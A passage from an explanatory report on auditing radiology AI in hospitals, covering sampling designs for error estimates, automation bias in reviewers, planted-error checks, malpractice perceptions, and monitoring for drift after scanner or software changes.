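| 0 | 500 | 5 | 43 |

Using all 500 reviews on a random sample is hard to justify. A split of 200 and 300 finds seven times as many errors, and its estimate is nearly as good because a full review of the top of the list leaves no uncertainty about that part. But every estimate in the table is poor. With only 100 errors in total, 500 reviews can't measure the rate well however the hospital divides them.

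A sensible plan is to favour the random audit while a product is new and nobody knows how good the ranking is, then move towards 400 targeted and 100 random reviews per round, pooling the random cases across rounds. After six rounds of 10,000 scans at that split, the hospital would have 600 random cases. If the targeted reviews had found 300 errors and the random cases contained three, the estimate would be 300 + 57,600 × 3/600 = 588 errors in 60,000 scans, or just under 1%. Pooling works only if the AI, the scanners and the patients have stayed much the same.

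### The sample has to be random

*Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes three ways to choose cases for spot checks: at random, weighted towards riskier types of case, or ad hoc when staff report a suspected problem. Ad hoc reports, like the button clicks described earlier, can't support a weighted estimate, and risk-weighted checks can do so only if someone records how likely each case was to be chosen.

 

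People are also bad at choosing at random. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* checked a brain-bleed product used by a British teleradiology company. For the audit, 30 radiologists "randomly selected" cases from a shared worklist. Their choice depended on which hospitals' systems they could log in to, so some hospitals may have supplied more cases than others for reasons unrelated to the AI. A computer should draw the sample, and reviewers should not be able to replace cases they find tedious.

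Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists' ability to find discrepancies* describes an American hospital where software randomly picked the cases for radiologists to check each other's work. The rate of significant discrepancies they reported rose fivefold. Random selection may explain only part of the rise, because the new tool was also built into the image archive and easier to use.

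### Sampling by subgroup

The AI can have an acceptable average error rate and still work badly for one group of patients. Suppose 480 of the 9,600 remaining scans (5%) come from a mobile scanner. A random sample of 600 would include about 30 of them. Even if none of the 30 had errors, the error rate on that scanner could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. The rule applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex in drug trials. Bounding the error rate at 1% in every group therefore takes about 300 error-free cases from each.

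The hospital can instead review the same number of scans from each group, whatever the group's size. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this in simulated audits, taking half of each sample from each of two groups. The hospital must then correct for the unequal sampling rates when it estimates total errors. Suppose it finds six errors in 300 of the 480 scans from the mobile scanner, and one error in 300 of the other 9,120. Scaling up each group separately gives 480 × 6/300 + 9,120 × 1/300, or about 40 errors. Pooling the results would give seven errors in 600 scans, which projects to 112 errors among all 9,600.

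*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, uses the same weights. It groups cases by an AI judge's labels and weights each reviewed case by the size of its group divided by the number of cases sampled from that group. By contrast, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) split 32 reviews evenly among four groups, one of which contained 82% of the cases. This concentrated the reviews on disagreements, and the paper rightly says that the result does not estimate how often clinicians would agree overall. Weighting could not have made it a reliable estimate, because only eight cases were reviewed in each group.

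A hospital that examines many subgroups will find some that look bad by chance. If it tests 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% even if the AI works equally well for everyone. The hospital can reduce this risk by naming a few groups in advance, such as each scanner, inpatients and patients who have had brain surgery, and by checking any unexpected result on new cases.

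### Test the ranking before relying on it

The example assumed that the top 400 scans hold half of the errors. A hospital can test this assumption on past scans with known results, provided nobody used those scans to build the ranking or choose its cut-off. It ranks the scans, counts the errors in the share it could review, and compares that count with the number found by random selection and by a free ranking, such as one based on the AI's own score. A hospital has no reason to pay for an elaborate ranking that finds no more errors than the free one.

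The cut-off may need to differ between findings. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* studied software that checks organ outlines for radiotherapy. It used separate validation data to plot sensitivity against uncertainty for each organ, and set a different cut-off for each.

The test needs many errors. Alshamlan's capture rate of 35% is based on only 34, so its 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 52%. Deliberately including suspicious cases only partly solves this. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), from outside medicine, aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged cases in each of several collections. It still had difficulty reaching its target of 100 confirmed problems, and its estimates of sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

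A random sample of everything below the cut-off is a fairer test of a ranking than the very bottom of the list. *Automatically pre-screening patients for the rare disease aromatic l-amino acid decarboxylase deficiency* ranked patient records by computer, and reviewers read the top 200 and the bottom 200. In the top group they found 45 patients who needed a closer look, and in the bottom group they found none. This shows that the ranking contains some information, but it is a generous test, because patients the ranking misses are more likely to be in the middle than at the very bottom.

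A short pilot may be enough to choose between rankings. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, could predict the best way to select medical images after using 15% to 30% of the labelling budget. In the example, that would be 75 to 150 of the 500 reviews. They were selecting images to train an AI, so the result may not carry over to audits.

Once the ranking is in use, the random audit keeps testing it. With 50 errors in the top group and an estimated total of 98, the capture rate is about 51%. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 190, so the capture rate could be as low as 26% or as high as 83%.

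### Few studies compare targeted and random review directly

The evidence that targeting finds more AI errors comes mostly from calculations on scans with known answers, like Alshamlan's and those for the Stanford monitoring model. Hardly any medical-imaging studies have had reviewers audit a deployed AI using both targeted and random samples and compared the results. The closest ones looked for radiologists' errors.

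In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to enhance peer review*, software searched 2,573 chest CT scans for suspicious liver lesions that the reports had not mentioned. It flagged 136 scans, and radiologists confirmed a missed lesion in 13, about one in ten. The study calculated that without AI, radiologists would have to review at least 66 scans to find each missed lesion, but it did not include a review of a random group for comparison.

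Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes a comparison of random and nonrandom review. In the random arm, ten radiologists in an abdominal imaging department reviewed nearly 1,700 randomly selected cases in a year and found 44 minor discrepancies and no major ones. In the nonrandom arm, colleagues submitted cases in which they had already noticed an error. That guarantees a high yield, but it does not test whether a ranking can find errors nobody has noticed.

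Targeting can also improve the yield by much less than the 12.5-fold assumed in this section's example. In the Dutch chest X-ray study by Topff and colleagues, only about one in 150 of the software's disagreements led to a confirmed miss. Even if the other X-rays had contained no misses, choosing at random would have found one in about 720, so the software improved the yield at most fivefold.

Studies of training data do compare the two methods directly. In *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025), a model trained on X-rays chosen for their uncertainty had a 6% error rate when separating normal from abnormal, compared with 11% for a model trained on a random selection. But images that are useful for training are not necessarily the ones a deployed product gets wrong.

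### Label-efficient testing

A hospital often wants to know whether the AI has become worse. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a disagreement rate that rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. If each audit covered 100 cases, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. With 300 cases in each, this would happen less than one time in 100.

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to make such comparisons formally. The hospital decides in advance on the largest fall in performance it would tolerate, τ, and on an acceptable risk of a false alarm, commonly 5%. If *M*₀ is performance before deployment and *M*₁ is performance now, the test chooses between

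H₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ and H₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

and sounds the alarm only if the results would be improbable under H₀. A second version compares current performance with a fixed minimum. The standard formulas need at least five expected errors, which means about 500 random cases at an error rate of 1%.

Each case needs an expert's verdict, which machine-learning researchers call a label, so Dolin and colleagues look for tests that need fewer labels. They suggest, among other things, labeling the cases where the model is most uncertain, because it often performs worst on them. Reviewing only those cases would bring back the bias described above. A hospital that compared this year's uncertain cases with last year's random ones would see a drop in performance even if the model was working as well as before.

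Kossen and colleagues offer a way round this. They still draw cases at random, but give suspicious cases a higher chance of selection, and then count each error in inverse proportion to that chance. In a simplified form that allows the same scan to come up twice,

estimated errors = (1/*M*) × sum of 1/*q* over the errors found

where *M* is the number of reviews and *q* is the chance of picking that scan in each draw. With 10,000 scans and 500 reviews, an error in a scan with an average chance of selection counts as 20 errors. In a scan with ten times the average chance it counts as two, and with a tenth of the average chance it counts as 200. The estimate is right on average and can be far more precise than one from plain random sampling, but a single confident error can throw it off badly. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every scan limits the damage.

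The method works best when a separate model is used to identify suspicious cases, because comparing a model's predictions with themselves reveals no disagreements. A hospital with a monitoring model already has such a model. However, Kossen and colleagues tested the method on standard datasets of small everyday images, not on medical scans.

Dolin and colleagues also point to a test that some of them developed, which Li, Berisha and Dasarathy (2025), in *Advanced Tutorial*, explain. It asks whether two groups of cases differ when finding out which group a case belongs to is expensive. For an audit, the groups would be the scans the AI got right and the scans it got wrong. The test would run like this:

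1. Reviewers check a small random sample.
2. A program learns from their verdicts to predict which scans the AI gets wrong.
3. Reviewers check the scans that the program considers most likely to be wrong, and an equal number that it considers most likely to be right.
4. The program measures how clearly the right and wrong scans differ, then shuffles the verdicts many times to see how often chance produces as clear a difference.

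Choosing extreme cases makes a real difference easier to detect. It doesn't increase false alarms, because if the AI's errors were unrelated to the images, the reviewers' verdicts would be equally random whichever scans they opened.

A sequential version lets the hospital stop reviewing early. The hospital keeps a score that starts at 1. After each review, it multiplies the score by the verdict's overall frequency divided by the probability that the program had given that verdict. If the program predicts well, the score shrinks, and the hospital can stop once it falls to 0.05. The risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however often the hospital checks the score. If right and wrong verdicts are equally common and the program always gives the true verdict a probability of 60%, the score falls below 0.05 after 17 reviews, since (0.5/0.6)^17 is about 0.045.

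Radiology AI is a harder case because its errors are rare. With an error rate of 1%, a first random sample of 500 would give the program only about five errors to learn from. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) reports good results on artificial data, handwritten digits and an Alzheimer's disease dataset, but none of these tests involved auditing a deployed product. A positive result would also show only that the errors cluster in some recognisable kind of scan, such as those from one machine. The hospital would still need the random audit to find out how many errors there are.

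## Make sure the reviewer catches the error

The previous section assumed that a reviewer who opens a scan the AI got wrong always recognises the error. Experiments show that radiologists often don't, especially when they can see the AI's answer. They may accept a wrong answer (automation bias) or dismiss a right one (automation neglect, or algorithmic aversion). Their attention can also slip because nearly every case they open is fine.

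### Following a wrong AI

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the results.

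| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions help readers. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, with the same people reading alone. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% (ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI.

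The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the AI's help. One reason may be that the AI shows a suspicion score beside each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when reading alone. Only two did so with the AI, which gave its marks scores of just 35 and 10 out of 100.

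Eye-tracking cameras showed that, for cancers the AI had missed, readers' gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the readers' misses to this reduced search. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers using the AI missed nearly half the cancers they had found alone. Some probably looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless.

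Experience protects against false alarms better than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 without AI to 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers gave 19 of 30 both times. But Kocak (2026), in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, notes that when the suggestions in the 2023 mammography study understated a finding, they misled readers of all experience levels equally. A hospital therefore can't assume that a senior reviewer will catch the AI's misses.

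### Dismissing a right AI

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes an experiment by economists in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays and gave the AI's output too little weight. In an invented example, a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then flags the finding, which it does nine times as often when such findings are present as when they are absent. If the two judgements are independent, the odds become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. A radiologist who gives the flag half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 3 (the square root of 9) instead of 9, arrives at 43%, and may leave the finding out of the report.

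Something similar may happen in ordinary work. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) studied a hospital in Budapest where radiologists could choose to consult fracture-detection software. X-rays from 13 days in February 2024 showed 567 fractures. The software alone found 93.5% of them and the radiologists found 90.0%. The radiologists missed 57 fractures that the software caught, and caught 37 that it missed.

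These counts imply that every one of the 567 fractures was in the radiologists' reports or marked by the software, so radiologists who had judged every mark correctly would have found them all. The counts also imply that the software marked 88 suspected fractures that the reports left out, 57 of them real. However, nobody recorded which radiologists looked at the software's output, so radiologists may not have seen some of the 57 marks.

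The gap also matters less to patients because many of the fractures the radiologists missed were in people who had another fracture that the radiologist reported. Counted by patient, the software found 95.6% of people with a fracture and the radiologists found 95.1%.

The hospital's radiologists had found 89.0% of fractures in November 2023, before they had the software, so it seems to have made little difference. It may have made even less than the one-point rise suggests, because February's fractures were probably easier to see and the radiologists would probably have found more of them even without help. The software found 93.5% of the fractures in February, but only 87.8% when the researchers ran it on November's X-rays.

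### Does growing agreement show learning or deference?

A hospital can track how often its radiologists reject the AI's flags, but the figure is hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

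The radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. They may also have stopped checking carefully, or worried about being sued for rejecting a flag that proved correct. We can't tell these explanations apart from the rejection rate alone. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are false. Radiologists who have learned well might reject 12 flags, all of them false, while radiologists who defer too readily might also reject 12, five of them false and seven of them real clots.

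The study's other results don't show whether radiologists were accepting many more false flags. Accepting another 18 of every 100 flags would, other things being equal, raise the share of scans diagnosed with a clot by about 1.9 percentage points. The study found no discernible change in that share, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, enough to hide such a rise.

Follow-up scans provide little more evidence. The published percentages imply that only about 26 patients had a second scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's flag. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 of these patients had no clot and that eight had one. The radiologist might have missed those clots the first time, or they might have formed since.

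By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected no flags, but this may not mean they accepted flags blindly. A typical radiologist read only about 65 of these scans a year and would have seen about seven flags. With a true rejection rate of 12%, about four in ten such radiologists would reject none by chance.

A hospital can find out whether radiologists are deferring to the AI by having an independent expert check a random sample of the flags they accepted. If the share of false flags among them rises as radiologists reject fewer flags, the radiologists are deferring.

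### Staying alert when errors are rare

In the previous section's example, one in eight of the 400 top-ranked scans contained an AI error, but only one in 192 of the rest did. A reviewer doing the random audit could open a hundred scans without finding an error, and would come to expect no errors.

That expectation affects even an attentive reviewer. Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as likely to appear on a scan where the AI has made an error as on one where it hasn't. Among the top-ranked scans, a scan with the shadow has a 74% chance of containing an AI error. In the random sample the chance is about 9%, so a sensible reviewer could report an error in the first group and dismiss the same shadow in the second.

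People may also look less carefully when the AI finds nothing abnormal in an X-ray. Kocak cites a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time for such X-rays from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds and barely changed it for the others. Faster reading helps when the AI is right, but the abnormalities it misses are all in the X-rays that people read faster.

Lapses like these distort the hospital's error estimate as well as its case reviews. In the earlier example, the hospital estimated 98 errors after finding 50 in the top 400 scans and three in a random sample of 600. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of the errors in the top 400 and 60% of those in the random sample, the estimate falls to about 69 on average, which makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

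The hospital can correct for this by planting known errors. Staff take old scans on which an expert has confirmed an AI error and mix them with the cases for review. The share that the reviewer catches is the recognition rate, and

corrected number of errors = estimated number of errors / recognition rate

applied separately to the targeted and random groups. In the example this restores the 98. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the recognition rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Fifty extra head CTs would take about seven hours at the pace of the US veterans' service.

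Planting too many errors makes the test unrealistic, because a reviewer who keeps finding errors stays alert. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* planted 127 errors in reports to compare human and AI proofreaders. The planted error rate was higher than the 14.6% found in 800 consecutive real reports, so the paper treats the results as a stress test. The same caution applies to the mammography experiments, in which the AI was wrong far more often than a product in routine use should be. A hospital could plant a few old cases a month, tell reviewers that some cases are planted but not which ones, and make sure that nobody changes the original patients' records as a result.

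### Decide what the reviewer sees, and when

The table shows estimates of the radiologist time that different arrangements would add to 500 head CT reviews, which take about 72 hours at the veterans' service's pace. The estimates are based on the assumptions that a second look after seeing the AI's answer takes one minute and that one case in ten is disputed.

| Arrangement | Extra radiologist time |
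|---|---|
| Read first, then see the AI's answer | 8 hours |
| Hide which answer came from the AI | None, but staff must prepare the cases |
| Second reader for every case | 72 hours |
| Second reader for disputed cases only | 7 hours |
| Plant 50 known errors | 7 hours |

A reviewer who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer may still change their mind to match it. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the readers followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they read the mammogram first, they still changed a correct answer to match the AI in 33.9% of cases. The harm was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on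 the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, where people interpreted X-rays and then saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students.

Most of the benefit of reading before seeing the AI's output comes from recording the first answer, so that nobody can alter it later. Germany's lung screening rules, described earlier, require the first reading but don't require a record of it. Quality reviewers also need software that lets them hide the AI's marks. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, a draft standard, calls for the AI's analysis to be ready before anyone starts reading, but recommends marks that can be switched off so that trainees can form their own view first.

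**Hiding which answer came from the AI** may keep a reviewer from favouring a colleague's answer, which may have happened in the lung-nodule study described earlier. The colleague is not always right. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The four most senior radiologists disagreed with the AI in 319 readings, and the AI was right in 174 (55%).

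Staff can hide which answer came from the AI by reducing both answers to "bleed" or "no bleed" and labelling them A and B in random order. This is harder when the AI draws boxes and the radiologist writes sentences. There is little direct evidence that hiding the source makes radiology reviews more accurate, but it takes so little effort that it is worth doing.

**A second reader**
The American company vRad, which reads scans remotely, runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, explains that when the AI and the radiologist disagree, a second radiologist arbitrates and sends the case back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. Kocak describes a breast screening programme in which the AI checked mammograms that two people had cleared, and an arbitrator reviewed those it flagged. This found 0.7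 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Both schemes look for human errors, so they are only indirect evidence that a second person would catch more of the AI's errors.

Having a second reader check every case takes a lot of time for each extra error found. Suppose the top 400 scans contain 50 errors, and the first reader finds 40 of them and the second finds half of the remaining ten. The first reader spends about 1.4 hours per error found and the second about 11.5. It makes more sense to use the second reader where the first is unsure or has changed their mind after seeing the AI's answer. The second reader should record their own opinion before seeing the first reader's.

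**Explaining the flag.** A reviewer who knows why a case was flagged can go straight to the suspicious spot, but may neglect the rest of the scan. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that with AI, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately, but spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 83% of 24 radiologists searching a CT scan for lung nodules did not notice an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

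Evidence on whether explanations prevent automation bias is mixed. In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI halved the rate at which readers followed altered ratings, to about 17% to 18%. But the readers always used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice. The researchers also altered the AI's ratings but, as far as the published account shows, left its heatmaps unchanged, so a heatmap could have contradicted the false rating. This is less likely when the AI makes a genuine mistake. Kocak cites a randomised study in which biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points and explanations did not help.

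It is probably safest for reviewers to read the whole scan and record an answer before opening the reason for the flag. They also need enough time to disagree with the AI. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who correctly overruled a wrong AI took 89 seconds per mammogram, compared with an average of 79. A time target based on the average would discourage reviewers from correctly overruling the AI.

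### Mock jurors blame radiologists for overruling a correct AI

Radiologists also have to consider how a decision would look in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. When the AI had caught the bleed, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI.

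The same research group then tested whether the order of reading matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants considered a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed, after which the patient received a blood thinner and suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Carey gives 56.3% for a radiologist who used no AI.

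The participants were more forgiving when the radiologist had first formed an independent opinion, even though the patient suffered the same harm. The radiologist had overruled the AI in both versions, so this result does not support Carey's interpretation that jurors punish doctors who accept the AI's output without checking it. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but is likely to reduce liability.

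The participants responded to short written cases without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and few malpractice claims reach a jury. But radiologists may still act on what they expect a jury to think. In the 2025 experiment, agreeing with the AI was the safer choice whether it was right or wrong. A radiologist who accepted every flag and every clear result would avoid the situation participants judged most harshly, but would catch none of the AI's errors.

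Neither experiment tested a case in which a radiologist follows a false alarm and orders a harmful treatment, so jurors might also punish radiologists for deferring to the AI. Until someone tests that, a hospital can reduce the pressure to agree with the AI by recording the first reading and by not counting a reasoned disagreement as a mistake if the AI turns out to be right.

It can also measure how often the AI's flags are false. When participants in the 2025 experiment learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the Danish hospital and the US veterans' service described earlier, nearly four in five flags were false. A radiologist there would have a strong defence if accused of ignoring the AI, but only because someone had checked the flags.

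## Watch for changes in scanners, patients and software, and decide when to stop

An AI's measured error rate applies to the scanners, software and patients the hospital had at the time, and it may change if any of these change. Flanders and colleagues write that researchers most often attribute such drift to new scanning protocols, image processing and equipment. They also cite evidence that over 90% of AI models can get worse with time. That figure seems to come from a study of 128 model-dataset pairs from many fields, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading it as the share of medical tools that will deteriorate.

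A radiologist adapts easily to a slightly brighter image, but an AI may not, because it learned from images with a particular look. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes deep-learning models as highly sensitive to small differences in how an image looks. The resulting errors tend to cluster on one machine or after one date, which makes them easier to find than errors scattered across the year.

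### The images can change while the AI stays the same

In the Royal College of Radiologists' mammography example, mentioned earlier, the AI's recall rate tripled to nearly 50% of studies after a software upgrade to the imaging system. The AI had not changed, but the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. A new threshold for the upgraded software brought the recall rate back down.

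The original data, from a Scottish screening service, show two problems that the college's summary merges. The first was the manufacturer's standard threshold, at which the AI would have recalled about 48% of women over the whole period, most of which came before the upgrade. The second was the upgrade itself: with a threshold fitted to local mammograms, the AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before it and 24% to 39% after. Four machines were upgraded at different times, and the rate jumped on each when it was upgraded, so the upgrade almost certainly caused the jump. The human readers' recall rate barely changed. Using a separate threshold for each software version cut the AI's overall rate to 13%.

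A threshold can also be wrong from the first day if the data behind it are old. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they reset the threshold, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

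### New versions and unsuitable patients

A software update can change the AI's answer on the same scan. In the college's second example, a hospital updated software that measures lung nodules, then compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up.

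The comparison does not show which version was right, and an update may well improve the product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, 2026) compared two versions of one mammography product on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave a high risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. A hospital that used the old scores to choose cases for review would still have to set its cut-off again.

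Hospitals can prepare for AI updates by keeping a collection of scans with known results and running each new version on it before switching. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes such a comparison, which used test sets from a British quality assurance scheme for human readers. A stored collection can't show how a scanner upgrade affects the AI, because all its images predate the upgrade.

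Sometimes an AI is used on patients it wasn't designed for. In the college's earlier hypothetical case, a triage AI for adults left a child with a brain bleed waiting for hours. Software that read the patient's age from the scan's data could have moved the scan to the top of the list, with no need for statistics. In 2022, the American College of Radiology warned of an actual AI tool that had failed to detect a child's bleed. The guidance also cites a study that found it unclear whether 41% of devices were suitable for children. It advises hospitals to have the supplier confirm in writing which patients a product is for.

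### Move the reviews to the affected cases

Suppose a hospital scans 800 patients a month, 200 of them on a scanner that has just been upgraded. The AI used to be wrong on 1% of scans from every machine, but it is now wrong on 6% of scans from the upgraded one. That makes 12 errors a month on the upgraded scanner and six on the others. A radiologist with time to review 40 scans would find about one error by choosing at random from all 800, and about two by choosing 30 from the upgraded scanner and ten from the others. Those ten would also give some warning if errors had increased on the other scanners.

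At first, the hospital should pick the upgraded scanner's cases for review at random. Its usual ranking of suspicious cases was shown to work on the old images, and the upgrade may have shifted the scores the ranking depends on. The monthly error count will rise simply because reviewers are checking cases more likely to contain errors, so the hospital must weight the results, as described earlier, before comparing them with last month's.

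This works only if the hospital knows what changed and when. The platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* records the input, output, time and model version for every case, which lets staff sort errors by version. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that software at the Mayo Clinic in the United States sends an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time or an imaging setting falls outside the range seen before.

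Simply counting how often each tool runs can be just as useful. One of the clinic's tools, which traces nerve fibres on brain MRI scans, normally ran every week. Its count dropped to zero because staff had changed the description attached to the images, so the images no longer reached the AI. An accuracy audit would have had no new outputs to check. The clinic built these tools itself and mostly uses them to process or measure images, so its experience is weaker evidence about commercial products that look for disease.

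### How software spots an unfamiliar image

Hospitals don't always know about a change in advance. Software can look for images unlike those the AI has handled before, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested this on 898 chest X-rays from a British NHS trust. Some of the team work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

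A foundation model first turned each X-ray into an embedding, the list of numbers described earlier. The researchers condensed the list to 27 numbers, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the X-rays. The warning score adds up their squares:

T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₇²

A number close to its average adds almost nothing to the score, and one that is three standard deviations away adds 9. The average score is about 27, and the alarm sounded above 53.3. To set that level, the researchers resampled the X-rays 1,000 times, calculated the 90th percentile score each time, and took a value near the upper end of the 1,000 results.

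The alarm flagged 78 X-rays, or 8.7%. A cut-off set this way will flag slightly under a tenth of the images used to set it, however good or bad they are, so this share is not very informative. It is useful when the hospital sets the cut-off during a normal period and keeps it for later images, because a rise to 20%, for example, then means that something has changed.

Most of the flagged X-rays were unusual in some way. The published breakdown covers 66 of the 78, and includes 43 with poor positioning, 16 with implants or other devices and 12 with artefacts. But the study did not check whether the AI had misread any of them. The AI may correctly read an unusual X-ray, such as one showing a pacemaker. A head CT with a 3 mm bleed looks much like a normal scan, so it would probably not be flagged even if the AI missed the bleed. The hospital should therefore review samples of both flagged and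 unflagged images and compare how often the AI was wrong in each.

Other tests have been easier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), a study led by FDA researchers, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues separated chest X-rays from other types of image with 99.5% accuracy. In a simulation with 100 X-rays a day, their system detected within two days that the share of images of the wrong type had risen from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on 100 images, half of them brain MRI scans and the rest photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. Such software can stop a knee X-ray from reaching a chest AI, but these results don't show how well it would detect a new version of mammography software, which is a much harder task.

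### A control chart for disagreements

Once the AI and the radiologists are both reading scans, the hospital can chart how often they disagree. A control chart, a tool borrowed from factories, plots a rate over time and marks the range that chance would normally produce. If the usual disagreement rate is *p* and the hospital compares *n* cases a month, the upper limit is commonly set at three standard errors:

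upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a usual disagreement rate of 3% and 500 cases a month, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97/500), or about 0.76 percentage points, and the limit is about 5.3%. A typical month has 15 disagreements, and 27 would trigger the alarm. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a pneumothorax AI whose disagreement rate rises from 3% to 8%, which would mean 40 disagreements here, far above the limit. The college suggests reviewing the affected cases and monitoring all pneumothorax detections more closely until someone finds the cause.

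A smaller department could miss the same rise. With 100 cases a month, the limit is about 8.1%, so a rate of 8% would not trigger the alarm.

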